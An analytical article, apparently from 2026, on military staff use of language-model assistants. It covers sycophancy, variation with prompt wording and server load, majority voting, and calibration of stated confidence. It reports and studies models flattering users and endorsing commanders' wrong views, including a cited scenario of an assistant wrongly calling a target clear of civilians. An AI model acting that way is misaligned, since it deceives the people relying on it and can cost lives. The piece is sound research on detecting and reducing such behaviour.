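The table compares two hypothetical assistants for a commander who starts out 60% sure.

| | Agreeable assistant | Independent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when he is right | 95% | 85% |
| Agrees when he is wrong | 70% | 15% |
| Chance he is right after it agrees | 67% | 89% |
| Chance he is right after it objects | 20% | 21% |

Agreement from the assistant that tends to agree with the commander should raise his confidence by only seven percentage points, compared with 29 for agreement from the independent assistant. If he mistakes the first for the second, he will feel 89% sure of views that are wrong a third of the time.

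An objection from either assistant should lower the commander's confidence in his view to roughly 20%, so he should take an objection seriously even if he suspects that his assistant is agreeable. But an agreeable assistant will object to only 30% of his wrong views, whereas an independent one will object to 85%.

In practice, nobody at the headquarters is likely to know a and b. *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a US Army War College article, points out that nobody can know in advance whether a plan or an assessment of enemy intent is right, and that people may still disagree about whether it was right afterwards. A failed plan may have been the best one available.

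### The military argument

Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy harms a military in the short term by aggravating officers' existing biases, and in the long term by leading the organization to trust the system too much. *“Digital yes-men”*, a summary by the Asser Institute, the Dutch research center where Kwik works, describes an assistant telling an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there.

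On June 9, 2026, China's military newspaper, PLA Daily, also warned that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper expected this to cause more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

Neither article includes measurements from a command staff. Civilian evidence supports parts of the argument, since Batista and Griffiths found that a chatbot can strengthen a wrong belief, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more than critical ones. No one yet knows how often this changes a military decision.

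Some officers also told their commanders what they wanted to hear long before chatbots existed. A captain may keep quiet to protect his career, but he still has his own opinion, and he may share it with the chief of staff or speak up when lives are at risk. Over time, a commander can also learn which officers are willing to contradict him. One advantage of a model is that the staff can start a new session with no trace of the commander's view, whereas the captain can't forget what he heard at the morning briefing.

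The comparison gets worse for the model when every staff section uses the same one. Suppose the intelligence, operations and logistics sections all endorse the commander's view. If each had the independent assistant's rates and made its errors independently, their agreement would raise his confidence from 60% to 99.6%. If all three passed on one model's answer, their agreement would count as a single endorsement, which would raise his confidence to 89% if the model were the independent assistant and 67% if it were the agreeable one. Real sections have different documents and some knowledge of their own, so the effect of their agreement lies between these two cases.

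The commander may not notice that the three papers share a source. Defense One describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper arguing that language models make their users' reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author, told the outlet that the models also remove signals about who wrote a text. A commander who used to recognize his logistics officer's caution in the officer's writing may no longer see it.

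### Which remedies help?

Withholding the commander's view from the model is the best-supported way to reduce sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues had one model rewrite the user's assertion as a question and pass only the question to a second model. This reduced sycophancy more than anything else they tried. Having a single model restate the assertion as a question before answering worked less well, but better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little.

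A staff has to tell the model the commander's aims, because a plan must serve them, but it can leave out his beliefs about the enemy. For example, it can say that he wants to hold the river without saying that he thinks the enemy is withdrawing. To get criticism of his preferred plan, the staff could submit it among several others without saying which he prefers, though the amount of detail in each plan might still reveal his preference.

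**Asking neutral questions** is easier, and the UK AI Security Institute recommends it to users in its summary of *Ask Don't Tell*. The institute cautions that the study used single exchanges about matters with no correct answer. A neutral question such as "Is the enemy withdrawing?" also singles out one explanation, and Parikh found that the wording of a neutral question affects how often models say yes. It is probably better to ask, "What is the enemy doing, and which reports suggest otherwise?"

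Some developers and researchers try to reduce sycophancy simply by adding instructions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses for comparison an instruction to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, but the results from Dubois and colleagues suggest that a staff should not rely on it alone.

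Retraining could address the cause. The Asser Institute suggests training models on conversations that challenge wrong assumptions, and penalizing them for agreeing when the user is mistaken. Such training may explain why newer models resist "right?", though Parikh could not establish the cause. If it does, the improvement can be narrow, since these models still agree with plainly stated preferences. Training can also go too far. If a model objects to 70% of the commander's views whether they are right or wrong, its objections give him no information about whether he is right.

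Kwik thinks user training must complement design, because designers can never remove sycophancy completely. Officers could learn to avoid phrases that invite agreement. Warnings alone may achieve little. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice had much the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a person, and that it had more effect on those who considered the adviser objective. It would be more practical to train officers in a fixed routine of writing down the commander's view, leaving it out of the request, and then comparing it with the assistant's answer.

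## Can one reliability figure describe the assistant?

One reliability figure could describe many earlier aids fairly well because they stayed the same after testing. A language-model staff assistant can be right 90% of the time in a test but far less often for a particular officer, who may word requests differently from those in the test.

### What a fixed figure was good for

Few operators fully understand the machine they use. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that how much people rely on such a machine then depends on how much they trust it. Trust that matches the machine's real performance leads to appropriate reliance. Too much trust can lead to "misuse", in which people rely on the machine where they shouldn't, and too little can lead to "disuse", in which they reject useful help.

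A tested reliability figure helps operators decide how far to trust an aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments with imperfect aids and found that below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites the same review, gives about 75%, so the boundary is only approximate. A bad aid can do harm even though its users are free to ignore it. According to the same paper, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but they may keep depending on it after they would do better alone.

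The review covered diagnostic aids such as alarms, so 70% should not be treated as the minimum reliability for an assistant that writes plans. A commander can still use its reasoning to ask whether the assistant is right often enough to improve on his staff's unaided work, but he needs a reliability figure for the answers he will actually get.

### Three assistants that are all 90% reliable

Suppose a test team asks an assistant 100 questions, each in ten different wordings, and finds that 90% of the answers are right. The assistant may have scored 90% with every wording, or 97% with nine of them and 27% with the tenth, since (9 × 97 + 27) / 10 is also 90. In the second case, an officer who habitually uses the tenth wording has an assistant far below the break-even point, despite its 90% average.

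The law of total variance shows where such differences can hide. Score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let m(i, w) be the share of runs that are right for item i (a question) in wording w, and m(i) its average over all the wordings. Then, with E for an average,

Var(Y) = Var[m(i)] + E[Var(m(i, w) | i)] + E[Var(Y | i, w)]

The terms, from left to right, are the variance between items, between wordings and between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates item variance from run variance, and Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) separate item variance from wording variance in *Brittlebench*.

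For answers that are either right or wrong, the total is p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the total is 0.09 however it divides among the three terms. The table shows the extreme cases.

| An assistant that is right 90% of the time | Source of the variance | What helps the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90 questions, always wrong on the other ten | Items | Learning which questions to keep from it |
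| Right on every question in nine wordings, wrong in the tenth | Wordings | Asking in several wordings |
| Right on every question in 90% of runs, whatever the wording | Runs | Asking several times |

Variation between items is the easiest to manage because it is stable. If the assistant summarizes supply reports well but miscalculates march times, a staff can learn this within weeks and assign the march times to a captain. Anyone who asks the same question twice can see variation between runs. Variation between wordings is more dangerous because an officer tends to phrase questions in his own way and never sees how the assistant would have answered a colleague's version.

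In the example with the bad tenth wording, the averages for the ten wordings have a variance of 0.0441, so wording accounts for at least 49% of the total variance. Even if the assistant scored the same with every wording, wording could still have an effect, because the assistant could get different questions wrong each time.

### How much does wording matter?

In one alarming early result, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found a spread of 76 percentage points in accuracy when they changed only the format of prompts, such as the spaces, separators and capital letters. Messing (2026) still cites that figure in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier findings that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could also swing accuracy, though models given hundreds of examples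 were much less sensitive to their order. A staff rarely supplies worked examples, but it does supply reports in some order, and in the study of public deliberations the order of the opinions affected the summaries.

Some of the sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. With the traditional scoring software, which is rigid about the form of an answer, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It probably should be 1.7.)

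The averages were much steadier than earlier research had suggested, but results on individual questions still varied. People also checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of those questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% did. A steady average can be enough for a developer ranking models, but a staff that asks about the bridge once needs that answer to be right.

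Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written. Romanou and colleagues altered prompts in ways that left the right answer unchanged and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over six benchmarks. For paraphrases, that loss was only 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. For changes to individual words, such as typos and stray spaces, it was 6.5 and 9.3 points, which is worrying because officers working at night may make such errors. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. But when Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

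Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the two commercial models' results to prompt changes. Across all their models, prompt changes accounted for over half the variance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Messing, also using MMLU, attributed 2.7% of the variance to prompt changes, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Messing's percentage is a share of the uncertainty in the average score, and a wording that helps on one question and hurts on another has little effect on an average. Romanou and colleagues counted every answer that changed between right and wrong. They also tried harsher changes than rewording and ran each prompt only once, so their percentage includes run-to-run variation and is an upper limit on the effect of ordinary rewording. An officer with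 a single question is still closer to the situation they measured.

Exams may also be a poor guide to open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, while variation within the same model and prompt accounted for 11%. For fluency, the number of ideas produced, the figures were 4% and 34%. The relative effects of wording and chance therefore depend on what the tester scores, even when the tasks are the same.

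Small models can be much more sensitive to wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports that, in a test with 48 prompts in Twi, a Ghanaian language, one paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose a particular answer from 71% to 4%. Few brigades will work in Twi, but a headquarters that loses its connection may have to use a model of that size.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Identical prompts can get different answers on different runs. Sampling is the obvious cause, but the variation can persist at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

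This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a calculator that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

Rounding makes the answer vary only if the numbers are added in a different order. This can happen because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its software may change the order when the batch size changes. The officer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

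*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences matter when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. If "bridge" and "river" are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such divergences were sparse and concentrated at a few positions across thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds. Even one divergence can change where a convoy is sent. Messing cites tests by Yuan and colleagues in which these technical factors produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

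A variance table can also understate how much answers change between reruns. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeats, but that share seems to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If so, a change in a single answer, independent of the others, would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

Engineers can remove the batch effect with software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving systems have begun to adopt it. A headquarters that may have to reconstruct a decision for an inquiry has good reason to ask for it. But a repeatable answer can still be a guess. Messing points out that temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty. If "bridge" has a probability of 34% and two alternatives have 33% each, the assistant will put the convoy at the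 bridge every time, and an officer who asks three times will be wrongly reassured by the consistency.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. GPT-4o kept its name after the update that made it flatter its users, so a unit that had tested the assistant a week earlier would have had a reliability figure for a different product. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same open model can perform differently at different providers. One likely cause is quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits. A reliability figure therefore needs a date, a model version and a provider.

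Nor can a staff assume that an upgrade brings steadier answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from 24 months of releases on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose, but reliability improved only slightly. They define reliability through 12 separate measures, one of which scores consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, so a high score for consistency is worth little without the accuracy next to it. Their measure of robustness to wording has a similar gap. It divides accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the originals, and would miss a model that fails on different questions each time but equally often.

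### Advice in simulated crises

A crisis, unlike an exam question, may have several reasonable answers, so Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a model's advice varied and did not grade it. Five models advised the American president in a simulated confrontation with China over Taiwan. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, and software compared the meaning of every pair of answers.

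On the resulting scale, 0 means two texts are identical and 1 usually means they are unrelated. To interpret the scores, the researchers altered other texts. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

All five models gave answers that differed by more than rephrasing could explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. Both began with diplomacy at the United Nations, but one then advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defenses and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

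A temperature of 0.2 reduced the inconsistency without eliminating it. The researchers also set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt in 20 equivalent ways. The rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.2, or less in GPT-4's case. In their abstract, they claim more strongly that equivalent wordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling does. Prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had larger effects, but a different crisis may well call for different advice.

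Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, examined how models' recommendations change with the country and the options offered. For their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, seven models chose among fixed responses to 400 scenarios. When the choice was between force and no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that option was added.

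A staff that asks for a choice among courses of action therefore influences the answer by which options it lists, as it would with a human adviser. Jensen and colleagues didn't test the effect of wording. At least two reviewers read each scenario to remove loaded language, which should reduce bias but doesn't measure what remains. Since the scenarios have no right answers, the benchmark can't supply a reliability figure. The two studies show that such variation can occur in military advice, but their models date from 2024 or earlier, so its present size is uncertain.

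### Human staffs vary too

A commander who gives the same problem to two staffs will get two different plans, so variation alone is no reason to reject a model's advice. The crisis studies don't show whether models vary more than staffs do, because Shrivastava and colleagues compared models only with each other, and Jensen and colleagues left a comparison with human experts to future work. If a model varied less than a brigade's officers, that would count in its favor.

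Human disagreement, however, is usually informative. A logistics officer may argue for waiting because he knows fuel is short, and if he changes his mind overnight, he can usually explain why. When a model's answer changes because the server was busy, the commander learns nothing about the enemy from the change. He also can't see the assistant's disagreement as he can his officers', because he is shown only one of the 20 answers it might have given.

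The model's variation is at least easier to measure, since a staff can give the model the same request 20 times in a few minutes.

The acceptable amount of variation also depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically. A staff should expect nearly deterministic behavior from an assistant that only copies coordinates from reports into a table. If the assistant suggests courses of action, different answers may be useful, as long as somebody sees more than one of them.

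### Would asking five times help?

Asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two roads and is right in 70% of runs, with independent errors. The majority of five runs is then right about 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the assistant is instead always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, all five runs agree and the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Most assistants will fall in between. For example, an assistant that is right in 90% of runs on 60 questions and in 40% of runs on another 40 also averages 70%, and voting raises this only to 72%. On the 40 harder questions, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because it favors whichever answer the model gives most often.

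*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on programming problems. Depending on the model, 59% to 95% of the variance in scores came from differences between the problems, so more runs could reduce only the remaining 5% to 41%.

Repeating a prompt also doesn't show how much the answer depends on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the most important genes from identical data. One prompt could give highly stable lists over repeated runs while a very similar prompt gave a different list, so rerunning either one would not have revealed the problem. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may justify some of the difference between the lists.

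Extra runs are therefore more useful when the wording varies. Messing compared ways of using a fixed number of runs to estimate a model's accuracy. Asking each question three times in the same words left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding more questions and then more wordings. At the brigade, three officers could each write their own request about the northern road, without mentioning what the commander thinks.

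Voting across runs can't correct an error that every run shares, such as one caused by the missing report of the trucks at the brigade. Five votes for the northern road would still look like strong support. Adding another supplier's model might help with mistakes that come from training, but that model would lack the same report.

Voting also requires countable answers. Five prose plans may all call for reinforcing the northern road, but at different times and with different units, so the officer has to reduce each plan to a choice, such as north, south or wait. He should then give the commander the vote count as well as the winning choice, because a three-to-two split is a warning the commander would miss if given only the winner.

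## Can stated confidence work like a graded alarm?

Stated confidence can work like a graded alarm only if someone has measured how often the assistant is right at each confidence level, and few staffs will have that measurement. Asking the same question several times shows roughly how much the answer varies, but an officer in a hurry will ask the assistant how sure it is. The reply is called verbalized confidence, the certainty a model states in words or as a percentage. It resembles the output of a likelihood alarm, which has several levels, each for a different probability that the threat is real.

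### What graded alarms did for their users

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and people start to ignore one that often sounds for harmless events. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a simulated monitoring system that instead indicated how likely it was that a signal was present. Participants used it while doing a tracking task and watching four numbers for the signal. The likelihood information could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and it didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

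Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, counted people's responses at each alarm level. In the study, 44 students placed orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and couldn't inspect it. Every version of the alarm gave 68 alerts but divided them differently.

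| Alarm | Alert | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three states | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four states | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Wrong decisions fell with each added level. Since the students could only guess among alerts of the same color, these figures imply that the two-state group repaired about 16 faulty containers and 22 good ones, while the four-state group repaired about 20 faulty ones and nine good ones. Only the drop in needless repairs was statistically significant, not the drop in missed faulty containers.

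The students ignored most yellow alerts, which was sensible because a miss and a needless repair cost them the same. If acting on a real threat prevents the loss, it pays to act when the probability of a threat is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, acting on an alert is justified when the probability of a real threat is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 9%, and ignoring a yellow alert would be a serious mistake. An air-defense crew under missile attack may well be in that position, so a low alert level that people learn to ignore can be dangerous.

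The number of levels may also matter less than it seems, because the four-state group treated its alarm almost like a two-state alarm with a strict threshold. *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, tested a strict two-state alarm directly. Like the four-state alarm, it improved people's ability to tell real alerts from false ones. People also missed the fewest real events with it, even though the alarm missed more of them, probably because people believed it when it sounded.

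Graded alarms seem to help most when people are busy. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to pick the real ones, particularly under a heavy workload. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people performed best when they had a graded alarm and could also check alerts against raw data. A staff officer who can open the patrol log can make the same kind of check.

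The students also practiced on 100 containers with feedback on every mistake, and then the researchers told them the true percentage for each color. An officer who reads "highly confident" has had no such practice and has no such percentage to go by.

### The same phrase at a 5% base rate

Suppose 100 of 2,000 contacts are hostile. The base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are real threats, is then 5%. A two-state alarm sounds for 90% of the threats and 10% of the harmless contacts. A graded alarm splits those same alerts into two levels. The high level sounds for 60% of the threats and 1% of the harmless contacts, and the low level sounds for 30% and 9%. A language model is given reports on the same contacts, and its output is "highly confident" of a threat for 60% of the real threats and 30% of the harmless contacts.

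| Signal | Threats | Harmless contacts | Right when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| High level | 60 | 19 | 76% |
| Low level | 30 | 171 | 15% |
| "Highly confident" | 60 | 570 | 10% |

The high alarm and the model's phrase pick out the same number of threats, but the phrase also appears for 30 times as many harmless contacts. In terms of odds,

odds after the signal = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

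The odds start at 1 to 19. The high alarm multiplies them by 60, and the model's phrase only doubles them.

The base rate also explains how a phrase can seem reliable in a demonstration but mislead a headquarters staff. If half the contacts in a test were hostile, "highly confident" would be right 67% of the time with the same hit and false-alarm rates. An officer who relied on that figure during a quiet week would overestimate the chance that such a contact was hostile nearly sevenfold.

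### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

A model can be well calibrated but unable to discriminate between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because its "95%" answers are never right. A staff could fix the second model by relabeling "95%" as "wrong", but relabeling can't help with the first because all its answers carry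 the same label.

Researchers usually elicit confidence by asking for an answer together with a probability, and then compare the probabilities with the results. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For calibration, they group answers by stated confidence and calculate

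expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence scores 0.10, which looks excellent, even though its confidence does not help identify its mistakes.

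### How well do current models do?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that work from 2022 showed models could express useful confidence with suitable prompts. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, though it tended to improve in more capable models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

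Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. Like people, they were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given sex and current age, and to estimate the chance that the guess was close. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. Across all versions of the task, the stated confidence of models that reason at length before answering nearly matched their accuracy, at 53.5% and 54.2% respectively. Ordinary chat models were overconfident, with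 66.5% stated confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

The newer models in *ConfidenceBench* range from good to very poor at stating their confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

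Accuracy alone can't explain the best scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, and if it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence carried information about which answers were wrong. That is encouraging for a staff, though questions with four listed options are much better defined than an assessment of enemy intent.

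*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. These probabilities averaged 61.7% for the 87 problems that remained after an audit, but the model solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

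The probabilities still helped to rank the problems, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. If the ratings were uninformative, the top group would do at least this well about 7% of the time, and several of the solved problems were linked, so this evidence is at most suggestive. The model also chose the problems itself, and a list of tasks that someone expects to manage will include many where they have overestimated their chances. But a staff that asks an assistant which intelligence gaps the assistant could fill would get the same kind of list.

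Even an AUC around 0.7 helps little when threats are rare. In the worked example, the phrase "highly confident" separates threats from harmless contacts with an AUC of 0.65, but nine in ten of the contacts it flags are harmless.

### What the reader infers

Even if a model has good information about its own accuracy, that information may not reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The main experiments had 301 participants.

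The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. For people reading the ordinary explanations, the AUC was only about 0.59 to 0.60. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to mean much. An officer who asks for a fuller briefing may feel surer of it without being any better at judging whether it is right.

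Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Among these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A staff officer who can check the sources could make better use of the doubt. These models are old, and the numbers may have changed, but longer explanations could have the same effect on readers of newer models.

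### What does "likely" mean?

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires American intelligence analysts to express uncertainty using one of two fixed sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
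| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a threat is "likely" when the high alarm in the worked example sounds, but "very unlikely" when the model is "highly confident".

The directive distinguishes an analyst's confidence from likelihood. Confidence describes the basis for a judgment, such as the quality and quantity of the sources, and analysts must not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. A research note from the National Intelligence University (NIU) uses an example to show why the two must still be consistent. An analyst could plausibly write that one country will "probably" invade another and have moderate confidence in that judgment, but it would be nonsensical to write that it "almost certainly" will and have low confidence. If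 a model reports "85% confidence that the enemy will withdraw", readers can't tell whether 85% is the chance of a withdrawal or a rating of the evidence.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested what probabilities 19 models assign to such words. The models ranked 11 expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The directive sensibly leaves that word off its scale. The researchers also had models turn a number into a word and the word back into a number. Leading models did this consistently, but a few others did no better than chance.

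This test used vocabulary without context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression of uncertainty when they judge the statement containing it to be true. A model summarizing an analyst's report could therefore strengthen a "likely" when the statement fits the rest of the reporting.

No published test appears to have checked whether models use the directive's terms as analysts must. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, but not the one on uncertainty. A test would have to check both whether the model's words match its percentages and whether events happen as often as those percentages predict, because a model could use "likely" only for probabilities of 55% to 80% and still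 be wrong most of the time.

Analysts may not be hard to improve on. A contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that analysts seldom use the scale, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. An assistant that always used it would at least make its judgments easier to score.

### Better ways to measure confidence

**Agreement across samples** measures confidence as the share of runs that give the same answer. It requires extra runs but can reveal uncertainty that the model doesn't state, though not an error that all the runs share. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to avoid the extra runs by training a small model to state its own level of agreement. The planned version failed, and only a later modification had some success.

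**Internal probabilities** distinguished correct from incorrect answers fairly well in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that, in small models, they do this substantially better than stated confidence. Commercial suppliers often withhold these probabilities, which are also harder to interpret when answers are in prose, because a model may divide its probability between "the northern road" and "the road in the north" without any doubt about the route. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steer its stated confidence toward that estimate. The method reduced calibration error in every model tested, but a staff could use it only on a model whose internals they can access.

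**Recalibration on local cases** needs no access to the model. A staff records the model's stated confidence on questions whose answers it can later check, then replaces each stated figure with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. If the assistant states 90% for 80 answers and 48 are right, the staff should read "90%" as 60%, give or take 11 percentage points. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions two more formal methods. For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to past cases. A constant of 2 turns 90% into 75% but leaves 50% unchanged. A conformal procedure has the model return a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate.

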